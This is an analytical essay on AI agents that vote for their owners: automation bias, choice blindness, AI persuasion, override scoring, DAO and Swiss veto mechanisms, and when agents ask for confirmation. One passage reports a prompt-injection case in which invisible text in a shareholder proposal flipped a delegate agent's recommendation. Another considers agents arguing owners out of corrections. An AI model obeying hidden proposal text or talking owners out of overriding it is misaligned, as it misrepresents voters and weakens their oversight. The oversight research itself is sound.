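Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In an error of commission, she follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.

Suppose an agent's summary of a grants proposal leaves out a clause that pays the proposer's own company. A voter who relies on the summary and misses the clause makes an error of omission. A voter makes an error of commission if she normally opposes fee increases, reads that her agent supported one, and leaves the vote alone because she assumes the agent had a good reason.

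In *Automation*, an early report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors. Eighty students did flight-monitoring tasks on a computer. About half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that their instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these 6, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In 6 other cases, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times (65%), and only one student never followed it.

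Students thought the aid was about 82% accurate, when it was 94% accurate, so too much faith in it doesn't explain these errors. They responded correctly to more events overall with the aid (88.7 out of 100) than without it (83.7). Similarly, a voter who never questions her agent may still end up with more votes she agrees with than if she cast them all herself.

Having a second person check a vote may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

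Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference, but those who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that hadn't been there.

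The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence from medical diagnosis and other areas that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Voters usually aren't accountable to anyone for their votes, so they may have less reason to check an AI's output than a pilot or a doctor has.

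### Altered copies of people's own answers

People often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice for a different one, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

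In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried a similar trick on voters during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. In the main group, 113 people marked how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left and right coalitions, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". While they did this, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side. He stuck it over the original, then asked participants to explain some of their answers.

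On average, each participant discussed four altered answers and corrected 0.9 of them, and 47% of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. People who described themselves as politically engaged, or certain of their views, did no better than others. Bigger changes were no easier to catch than smaller ones.

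The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant. For 92%, the total favoured the side opposite the one they had started on, and they all accepted it as their own. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale towards the altered result, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers the researchers didn't alter. One in ten switched firmly from one coalition to the other.

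The effect on voting intentions may depend on the setting. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such effect in Argentina. They also found that people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the US see themselves as more open to the other party's candidate, at least for a while.

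An agent's owner will probably be more suspicious than the Swedish participants, who thought they were looking at their own handwriting. But the participants had answered the same questions minutes earlier and were explaining their answers to someone, which should have made errors easier to notice. A voter who has never thought about a security audit has no earlier answer to compare with her agent's vote. Owners will probably catch more errors than the Swedes did on issues where they have firm views, and fewer on unfamiliar issues.

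Choice blindness also makes it harder to define a wrong vote. If a voter could sincerely argue for either answer, depending on which one she saw first, there may be no single considered choice for the agent to match. Some of the 20 wrong votes in the running example might then count as wrong only because of how she was asked. At a minimum, a fair test has to record her answer before she sees the agent's vote.

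### What share of errors people catch

Researchers can calculate a catch rate when they plant the errors themselves. The table compares the experiments above with two on AI agents' permission requests.

| Experiment | Error to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding test | A dangerous command | 14% |
| Hall and colleagues | Altered political answers | 22% |
| Skitka | Bad advice that the instruments contradicted | 35% |
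| Hossain and colleagues, plain request | A forbidden action | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, request with context | A forbidden action | 76% |

The running example assumed 40%, well within this range. The voter opens the notices for 6 of her 20 wrong votes. If she catches between 14% and 76% of those errors and acts in time on half of those she catches, she corrects between 0.4 and 2.3 votes a year. Even at the best rate in the table, more than 17 wrong votes stand, mainly because she never opens most of the notices.

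These tasks differ too much to rank the experiments by difficulty. The comparison within Hossain and colleagues' experiment is more informative because both groups judged the same kind of request. The helpful context in that experiment included the restriction itself, so a voting agent's notice could show the owner the preference that the vote might violate.

### When the agent's reasons change the voter's mind

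A notice that includes the agent's reasons may help the voter spot a mistake, but it may also persuade her that the agent was right. Language models have become very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in online chats. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans, including professional canvassers and elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. Of the people who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

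The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

A short notice should therefore persuade far fewer people than a 14-minute chat, the typical length in these experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two OpenAI models moved opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than single written messages did, or 41% and 52% more. Those figures imply that a message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A two-sentence notice would probably move it less.

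The risk is greater if the voter has to go through her agent to override it, as Event Horizon's users did. Nothing suggests that those agents argued back, but one that did could try to change the voter's mind each time she objected. If it talked her out of 48% of her corrections, the conversion rate in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, she would correct about 0.6 votes a year instead of 1.2.

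Telling the agent not to persuade may not stop it from changing people's minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories they believed with an AI. When researchers removed the instruction to persuade but still let the AI present relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from when the AI was told to persuade. Conspiracy theories are unusual because the facts mostly support one side. The AI's choice of facts could matter more on a budget proposal.

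People also seem to resist an AI less than they resist a person. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said there was little point in arguing with an AI because its position was fixed or it couldn't really hold an opinion. A voter might object more readily if the notice made clear that her objection would change the vote.

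An agent may prevent an override by making someone less sure of her view, even if it doesn't change her mind. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that political conversations with an AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. Someone who is no longer sure she supports a security audit may leave the agent's "no" vote in place.

Occasional remarks appear to have much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that experiments with assigned conversations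 probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to have one.

This somewhat eases the fear that owners will slowly adopt their agents' version of their views, although eight weeks is short compared with years of using an agent. It is less reassuring about individual notices, because a voter who opens one has already chosen to read about that question and sees the agent's reasons there.

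### Is a persuaded voter mistaken?

Suppose the voter would have supported the security audit, but her agent voted against it. She opens the notice, learns that the organisation paid for a similar audit three months ago, and decides that the agent was right. This could mean that the agent talked her out of correcting its mistake, or that she has now considered the question properly and the vote was right all along.

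There are good arguments for the second view. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. If the earlier audit happened, the agent has told the voter something relevant that she didn't know, as a good human adviser would.

But this defence depends on the voter being able to check the reasons, and people seem to be bad at that. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The voter might have changed her mind just as readily if the earlier audit had never taken place.

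Most of the change in opinion also fades. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A voter could therefore regret an uncorrected vote long after a five-day override window has closed. The fading doesn't prove that the original change was a mistake, since the effect of human persuaders also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4.

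If an agent can persuade many owners to take either side, their agreement after reading its reasons is weak evidence of how well it predicted their views. Event Horizon's idea of asking owners whether the agent had voted as they would have could therefore overstate the agent's accuracy. An operator can avoid this problem by having owners answer before they see the reasons.

### People who overrule too often

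Some people distrust machines even when the machines are right. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes this aversion as the opposite of automation bias and says it is often stronger when a task is subjective, ethically charged or high-stakes. Many political votes fit that description. The paper also cites experiments in which evaluators rated identical texts lower when they were labeled as written by AI, even when the label was false. An owner may likewise object to a vote mainly because software cast it.

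Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on how well people override recommendations. In a large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

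Angelova and colleagues estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. They matched the shares because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct among them. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so some judges released defendants whom others would have detained.

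On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. But 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the others did, so no one could have identified them by their override rates.

The better judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain people the algorithm rated low-risk.

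Judges can follow an algorithm too readily as well. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations may change how risky certain decisions are for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that the algorithm recommended.

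Governments often rely on human oversight anyway. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most research suggests that people can't do what the policies require.

A voter's overrides should be better than a judge's on questions she understands, because the judge has to predict what a stranger will do, while the voter only has to know what she wants. She also knows things about her own wishes that her agent doesn't. She could still overreact to a recent scandal, misread a proposal or reject an unfamiliar argument too quickly.

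### Scoring good and bad overrides

An operator can compare an owner's overrides with what would have happened if she had left the agent alone, much as Angelova and colleagues did for judges. A good override replaces a wrong vote with the right one, and a bad override does the reverse. On questions with two options, a simple score is

net correction rate = (good overrides − bad overrides) / wrong votes cast by the agent

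A score of 100% means the owner corrected every wrong vote and changed none of the right ones. A score of 0% means she did as well as the agent alone, and a negative score means she did worse. The table shows three owners who each override 12 of their agent's 200 votes. Of those 200 votes, 20 are wrong.

| Owner | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Net correction rate | Final match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
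| Careful | 10 | 2 | 40% | 94% |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 0% | 90% |
| Random | 1.2 | 10.8 | −48% | 85.2% |

All three owners have an override rate of 6%. An operator that published only this rate would make them look equally well served.

An accurate agent is easy to make worse. In the running example, the voter reads about 6 wrong votes and 54 right ones. If she objects to 40% of the wrong votes, she will have 2.4 justified objections. She needs to object to only 4.4% of the right votes to have just as many unjustified ones. In general, overrides improve the result only if

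chance of objecting to a wrong vote / chance of objecting to a right vote > agent's match rate / agent's error rate

If an agent is right 90% of the time, a person who checks its votes will correct more of them than she spoils only if she is more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong vote as to a right one. If the agent is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. These figures assume that she reads notices, and acts on her objections, equally often whether the vote is right or wrong. As agents improve, casual overrides become more likely to do harm.

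A vote on the catering budget counts as much towards the score as a vote on dissolving the organisation, though an operator could give more weight to the votes an owner cares about. With three or more options, an owner can also replace one wrong vote with another, which should count as neither good nor bad. The score also depends on knowing what the owner would have chosen after proper consideration. Blind audits can estimate this, because the owner answers before the agent's vote can influence her.

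### Helping people see errors

Asking the owner for her answer before showing her the agent's vote should reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests language models, but it also summarises earlier research in which people relied too heavily on AI less often when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Software can also compare the two answers, so the owner doesn't have to notice the difference herself. In the Swedish experiment, a computer with both answer sheets would have caught every change.

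The drawback is that she has to think about the question, which the agent was supposed to save her from doing. Answering all 200 questions would take as long as checking every vote, but answering only the 10 where the agent's vote seems most likely to be wrong would take about 45 minutes a year. Her first answer may also be hasty, so if it differs from the agent's, the system should show her the agent's reasons and ask which vote she wants, rather than replacing the vote automatically.

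Showing the owner the strongest reason against the agent's vote is a less certain remedy. It would give her a counterargument to a one-sided explanation, and might prompt an objection she wouldn't have thought of. But nine out of ten votes are correct in the running example, so most of these reasons would be against correct votes. Suppose they raised her chance of objecting to a wrong vote from 40% to 60%, and to a correct vote from 2% to 6%. Across the 60 notices she reads, she would make 1.2 more justified objections and 2.2 more unjustified ones. Opposing reasons are therefore better suited to a short list of doubtful votes than to every notice.

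The kind of explanation also matters. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase overreliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An owner would find it hard to check an argument about the merits of a marketing budget, but she would know at once whether a line from her profile, such as "You oppose all marketing budgets", is true. A notice that quotes the line behind a vote would help her find a mistake and fix its cause, with less risk that she is persuaded to adopt the agent's position.

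Warnings about AI persuasion have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning helped when people read it before talking to a persuasive AI. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. The studies covered different topics and used different warnings, so a voting service would need to test its own wording.

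Showing a confidence score for each vote could help by directing people's attention to the doubtful votes, but it could also make wrong votes with high scores even harder to catch. A general accuracy figure probably won't do much, since the students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its bad advice.

A voter's uncertainty might also be a useful signal that a vote is wrong. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they missed the change. A notice could include the question "How sure are you that you agree?" and let anyone who is unsure look at the vote again. No one appears to have tested this with voting agents.

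## When a few overrides can change a result

Whether uncorrected errors change a result depends mostly on whether they favour one side. Suppose 100,000 voters all have agents and, after considering a question, would split 51,000 to 49,000 for option A over option B. If agents miscast 4% of each side's votes, A loses 2,040 votes to B and gains 1,960 from it. A still wins, by 1,840 votes instead of 2,000.

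Now suppose the agents make mistakes only with A's supporters. A loses the same 2,040 votes and gains none, so B wins by 2,080, even though only about half as many votes are wrong as before.

Each override moves the margin by two votes, so 1,041 of A's supporters would have to override their agents to restore A's win. That is about 51% of the wrong votes. At the 6% correction rate in the illustrative chain, only about 122 would override, and B would still win by 1,836.

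The voters would be worse off still if they could only veto their agents' votes. Even if all 2,040 of them did so, B would have 49,000 votes to A's 48,960.

### Random errors and shared ones

If every vote has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong, the errors shrink the winner's lead but rarely reverse it:

expected lead = (1 − 2*e*) × true lead

At the running example's 10% error rate, about 10,000 of the 100,000 votes would be wrong. A would still lead by about 1,600, and chance would rarely change that lead by more than 400 votes. If the errors affected only A's supporters, 1,001 wrong votes would be enough for B to win.

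Chance matters more in small groups. If 100 voters split 51 to 49 and agents miscast 4% of votes at random, the less popular option would win more than one time in five.

One-sided errors are likely when agents share a cause of error, such as a model's bias towards a certain kind of proposal. Using a variety of models may not prevent this. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models than the site's own agents. Their opinions were still about as alike (0.747) as those of the site's agents (0.745), though similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong.

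Someone who writes a proposal could also cause one-sided errors on purpose. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes training an agent on his views about corporate governance. The agent recommended voting against a shareholder proposal on human rights risks at Microsoft, as he would have done. He then added a message to the proposal, invisible to human readers, claiming that large investors supported it. The agent switched to recommending a vote in favour.

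Such tricks worked only sometimes, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, is no longer among the strongest. But every agent reads the same proposal, so wording that fools one may fool many others built on the same model. Such wording would also push votes in only one direction. The essay describes a hypothetical future in which three AI systems cast 80% of shareholders' votes, and campaigners write for those systems instead of millions of investors.

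### Unequal use of overrides

Overrides can produce the wrong result if one side uses them more, even when every override corrects a real error. Suppose candidate A has 51,000 supporters, candidate B has 49,000, and agents miscast 10% of each side's votes for the other candidate. With no overrides, A loses 5,100 votes, gains 4,900 and wins by 1,600. If A's supporters correct 6% of their miscast votes and B's supporters correct 25% of theirs, B wins by 238.

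The best evidence on who would correct agents' votes comes from DAOs, and it suggests that wealthier members would. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines how 48 DAOs make decisions. In half of them, members vote on the blockchain and pay a fee for each transaction. Earlier research cited in the paper found that small holders pay much more per unit of voting power and that this keeps turnout low.

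Uniswap, a DAO in the study, holds a free opinion poll before each binding vote, which carries a fee. More people take part in the polls, but the binding votes draw more voting power. The fee probably puts off small holders, while large holders may skip the polls because the results aren't binding. If overriding an agent also required a fee, small holders would have more reason to leave wrong votes in place.

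It is less clear whether people who override are better informed or more partisan. In the Swedish experiment with altered answers, politically engaged people caught no more changes than others. Interest in politics may get people to open notices without making them better at spotting errors. Tasmania's Senate result suggests that organisation matters, since a senator's campaign told supporters how to vote against their party's order. In the Medicare study, lasting differences between people accounted for about a third of the variation in attention, so some owners would probably leave their agents' votes uncorrected year after year.

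The effect on equality is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question. A right vote adds one to the voter's side of the margin and a wrong vote subtracts one, so a voter whose votes are right with probability *m* has, on average,

influence = 2*m* − 1

An owner who never corrects a 90% accurate agent has an influence of 0.80. The voter in the running example, who corrects 6% of the agent's errors, has an influence of 0.81. An owner who corrects every error has an influence of 1.00, which is 25% more than an owner who corrects none.

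Without agents, someone who votes has an influence of 1 and someone who stays home has an influence of 0. Agents that vote by default could therefore make influence more equal, even if only a few attentive people override them, but only if the agents are about equally accurate for everyone. An owner whose agent is right 60% of the time has an influence of 0.20 unless she corrects it.

### Supervision by alarm

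Defenders of the override can argue that it doesn't have to be used often to be effective. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, make a similar argument about how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Congress can use "police patrols", searching an agency's work for problems, or rely on "fire alarms", procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency harms them. Alarms require less work from Congress, and legislators who rarely inspect an agency may still control it.

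*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a related dispute in which some scholars conclude that delegating power to expert officials amounts to giving it up, while others point to how much oversight takes place. Congress also does a lot of oversight without being prompted by a complaint.

A voter could ignore her agent's notices until a campaign group, a journalist or another member warned her about a particular vote, instead of checking every notice herself. This suits errors shared by many agents, which are the most likely to change a result, because one person who notices such an error can warn everyone it affects.

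### How the Swiss challenge laws

Switzerland's optional referendum has been an alarm of this kind since 1874. Opponents of a new law can force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Leuzinger, in *Threat of referendum 'sword' keeps politicians in check*, counts 2,459 measures that opponents could have challenged. They forced a vote on 177 (7%), and voters rejected 78 (3% of the total).

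Leuzinger argues that the referendum also affects laws that nobody challenges, because the majority in parliament seeks compromises with potential opponents. When parliament drafted an energy law to phase out nuclear power, the left and centre parties added money for energy-efficient renovations to win over business. The right-wing People's Party still forced a vote, but most of the centre-right Radicals backed the law and voters approved it in 2017.

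Compromise doesn't always succeed. After seven years of work, a pension reform passed parliament by a single vote, but voters rejected it. The right objected to higher monthly benefits, and the far left to a later retirement age for women. Swiss parties also share power in government, which encourages compromise, so it is hard to tell how much compromise the referendum causes.

A threat works on politicians because they want their laws to survive. A voting agent gains nothing if its vote stands, so only the company that runs it could be deterred. The company may fear losing customers or its reputation, but only if someone can show that many votes were wrong.

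The Swiss alarm also does more than an individual override, because it returns the whole question to the voters. Fifty thousand signatures are roughly 1% of the electorate. Under a similar rule in the election example, any 1,000 of the 100,000 voters, including B's supporters, could demand that everyone vote without agents. But the 1,041 overrides would all have to come from the 2,040 people whose agents voted wrongly.

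### Veto windows in DAOs

Some DAOs already let decisions take effect unless enough members object. Of the 48 that Pahari and colleagues studied, only Lido and Frax used this method. At Lido, which invests cryptocurrency for its users, routine payments go through unless holders of 0.5% of its tokens object within 72 hours, according to Lido's *Easy Track guide*.

Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, adopted a veto window for technical upgrades in August 2025. An elected board of developers approves each upgrade, which then goes ahead unless members veto it within a week. The *Optimism Gov Summary* presents this as oversight without constant voting.

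Few members used the veto in two windows that November. For one window, Optimism Foundation's *Upgrade 17* (2025) records objections from 3.4% of users (34 votes) and 0.6% of delegates, and none from the other two groups, networks and apps. The veto threshold was 11% if all four groups objected. For the other window, Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal* (2025) records objections from 0.9% of users and 0.7% of delegates.

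Few members had an obvious reason to object to Upgrade 17, which prepared Optimism for a change to Ethereum that could otherwise have halted some networks. So the result can't show whether enough members would have noticed a harmful upgrade.

Vetoes held by a small group have a clearer record of use. Pahari and colleagues identify ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring its tokens. Five failed, and in all five a trusted person or group could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At the DAO Venus, for example, a proposal to hand over control of the treasury won a majority of votes, but the veto holder cancelled it.

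These vetoes stopped takeovers but also let a few people overrule a majority. Like Event Horizon's committee veto, they are a poor way to catch agents that misread their owners.

### Watchers, signals and time

An alarm needs someone watching, a cheap way to signal a problem, and enough time to respond.

| Arrangement | Who has to watch | Signal needed | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss optional referendum | Citizens, parties and interest groups | 50,000 signatures | 100 days |
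| Optimism's upgrade veto | Delegates, users, networks and apps | 11% if all four groups object | One week |
| Lido's routine payments | Token holders | 0.5% of tokens | At least 72 hours |
| Override of an agent's vote | The agent's owner | One changed vote per wrong vote | Five days in the earlier example |

Someone with the power to veto a proposal may not be watching for bad ones. At Yuan Finance, the person who could veto proposals didn't cancel the one that let an attacker take over. Professional watchers may do better. *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post, puts the success rate of emergency interventions in blockchain systems at 10.9% in 2024 and 82.5% in 2025, and interprets the increase as a sign that the industry is becoming more professional.

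Signals can be too easy to send as well as too hard. If anyone could start a proposal that passes unless members object, an attacker could wear members out with a stream of bad ones. Pahari and colleagues note that DAOs therefore let only trusted people start such proposals. If objecting is too easy, a small group could block decisions that most members want. In Switzerland, voters sided with parliament in most of the referendums that opponents forced.

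In July 2024, members of the DAO Compound ran out of time to defeat a malicious proposal. They had already defeated two from the same group and probably expected this one to fail too. More than four-fifths of the votes in favour came in during the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with roughly 680,000 in favour. Compound later appointed someone to veto such proposals.

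Agents could cause the same problem if they all voted just before the deadline. The running total would look safe to A's supporters until it was too late for them to override. Some DAOs have rules that would help. On the last day, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, and three other DAOs extend voting by two days if turnout reaches the minimum late. Lido can also delay a decision after the vote, for 5 to 45 days, once holders of 1% of its users' deposits signal that they object.

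A few overrides can more easily change a result if an objection stops the decision from taking effect in the meantime. According to a Venice Commission report quoted in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*, voters are more willing to oppose a law that isn't yet in force than one they have seen applied.

Individual overrides could alert members that their agents' errors favor one side. In the election example with one-sided errors, about 122 of A's supporters correct their agents, too few to change the result. But if the operator publishes the number of overrides in each direction, members will see about 122 changes from B to A and hardly any from A to B. With balanced errors and the same correction rate, there would be about 122 in one direction and 118 in the other.

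Such an imbalance could trigger a delay and a warning to every owner, but it shouldn't change the count automatically, because one side may be better organised, as in the example where B's supporters corrected more of their wrong votes. A campaign could also ask its supporters to override votes that were right.

### Three readings of a low override rate

Owners may seldom override their agents' votes because they are satisfied with them or because they aren't paying attention. Deterrence could also explain it, if the operator keeps its agents accurate because it knows owners could correct them.

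| Reading | Wrong votes that stand | Overrides if agents become less accurate | Accuracy if owners lose the right to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Few | Rise | Stays the same |
| Inattention | Possibly many | Hardly change | Stays the same |
| Deterrence | Few | Rise until the operator fixes the fault | Falls |

The Medicare results fit inattention best, since people with badly fitting drug plans were barely more likely to choose for themselves. For voting agents, asking owners for their own answers before they see the agent's vote would distinguish satisfaction from inattention. It wouldn't distinguish satisfaction from deterrence, because in both cases the agents' votes would match their owners' answers. To distinguish those two, an operator could make overrides harder for a random group of owners, though this would weaken the threat of an override only if the operator managed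 that group's agents separately.

Deterrence is more plausible than each owner's low override rate suggests. If 10,000 owners corrected an average of 1.2 votes a year, the operator would receive 12,000 corrections, enough to find many recurring faults. But the operator might not fix them, especially if outsiders can't see the corrections and few owners leave.

More than one explanation could apply to the same service. For example, the operator may fix faults that attentive owners report but never learn about faults that affect only inattentive owners.

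### Why a little control makes people accept an algorithm

People can also be more willing to use an agent when they have the right to override it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could earn more for better predictions, and they could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

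When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, and to 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, with no detectable difference between the three limits. On average, those who chose an adjustable model used only about half to two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed.

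In a third experiment, everyone had to use the model for ten predictions and then learned how well they had done. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied. When choosing a method for the next round, 30% of them picked the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of the others. Some of this gap may be because people who couldn't adjust the model had made no predictions of their own, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate theirs would be.

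Dietvorst and colleagues see this as good news. The model predicted better than people did, so a little control led participants to rely on it more and earn more money. The right to override could bring a similar benefit if it persuades people to use an agent when they otherwise wouldn't vote.

But a more accurate prediction of a student's test score is better no matter who makes it, whereas a vote is right only if it matches what the voter would have chosen. Someone who would have voted carefully on 30 important questions could do worse by leaving them to an agent. Participants in the experiments also went through the predictions one at a time, so they could consider overriding each one. An agent's owner may accept it because she can override it, and then never do so.

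The second experiment gives the strongest reason to suspect that an override can reassure people without giving them much control. If people are nearly as willing to accept an algorithm when they can change it very little as when they can change it more, an operator could attract almost as many users with a weak override as with a good one. An override that closes after a day, or that requires arguing with the agent, might be enough to get people to sign up. High enrolment would then be weak evidence that the override works well.

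An operator could test this by telling some new users that owners correct 6% of wrong votes. If these users are just as willing to sign up as the others, they may value the agent for other reasons. If many of them decline, the override had been reassuring people more than it should.

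## Asking for confirmation before important votes

A voter's agent could ask her before casting any of the 200 votes where a mistake is likely or would do serious harm, instead of casting them all and leaving her to find the mistakes. The arithmetic behind such a rule is simple, but the agent has to know how likely it is to be wrong, and current models estimate this poorly. The outcome of a vote can also depend heavily on what happens when owners don't answer. In an example below, option A wins by 10 votes under one fallback and loses by 110 under another, although nobody's opinion has changed.

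### When a question is worth asking

A confirmation threshold determines which votes the agent may not cast until its owner approves. One sensible rule is to ask when

(1 − *q*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the probability that the agent's vote matches the owner's considered choice, *d* is the chance that she catches an error when asked, *L* is her loss from a wrong vote, and *c* is the effort of looking carefully. *L* and *c* can be in any shared unit. The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by looking.

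Suppose a careful look counts as a loss of 2 to her, and she catches 80% of errors when asked. If the loss from a wrong vote, *L*, is 10, the agent should ask when *q* is below 0.75. If *L* is 100, the agent should ask when *q* is below 0.975. If *L* is 2.5 or less, asking is never worthwhile, however unsure the agent is. At the running example's average match rate of 90%, asking is worthwhile once *L* is above 25.

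The rule doesn't account for voters changing right votes to wrong ones. If they did this to 2% of right votes, asking would do less good, and the cutoff for a vote with *L* = 100 would fall from 0.975 to about 0.95.

A simpler rule would have the agent ask only when it is both unsure and convinced that the vote matters. This rule can miss the most important votes. Suppose the agent is 97% likely to be right about dissolving the organisation, and the voter would lose 200 from a wrong vote. The expected saving from asking is 0.03 × 0.8 × 200 = 4.8, more than twice the cost of asking. An agent that asks only when it is less than 80% sure would vote without asking.

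### Why asking more often can correct less

The formula treats each request separately, but the voter has to divide her attention among them. As she gets more requests, *d* falls, partly through habituation. The table uses assumed figures to show how this could affect her 200 votes if her agent asks about the most doubtful ones first.

| Requests a year | Wrong votes among them | Chance she catches each (*d*) | Wrong votes corrected |
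|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 80% | 4.0 |
| 40 | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 17 | 35% | 6.0 |
| 200 | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |

If she gets 100 requests instead of 40, she sees five more wrong votes and corrects 1.75 of them, but she also corrects three fewer of the original 12. The downside of a request therefore includes the errors she will miss on other votes because of it. An operator could allow for this by fixing the number of requests, say at 40 a year, and using them on the votes with the highest (1 − *q*) × *L*.

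The best number of requests is hard to guess. Yan's participants were no more careful with about 10 requests than with 18, so *d* may not rise much once requests are few. An operator would have to test how many known errors owners catch when asked more or less often.

### What could trigger a request

| Trigger | Votes it catches | Votes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's uncertainty | Questions that the owner's profile doesn't settle | Confident mistakes |
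| High stakes | Large payments and changes to the rules | Small matters that this owner cares about |
| A close count | Votes where an override might decide the result | Votes that become close only at the end |
| Novelty | Subjects she has never voted on | Familiar subjects on which she has changed her mind |
| Reserved subjects | Anything she listed in advance | Subjects she didn't think to list |

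The closeness of a vote is the hardest criterion to use when deciding whether to ask for confirmation. The final margin isn't known on the first day of voting, and an agent that waits to see it leaves its owner less time to answer. The agent could vote early and ask only if the margin narrows, but by then other agents may be sending the same late request to thousands of people.

An owner can reserve certain subjects, such as mergers and board elections, to vote on herself, much as ExxonMobil's investors can exclude contested matters from their standing instruction. She decides this once, and no prediction is needed. Because the list of reserved subjects works even when the agent is confidently wrong, it complements a rule that relies on *q*.

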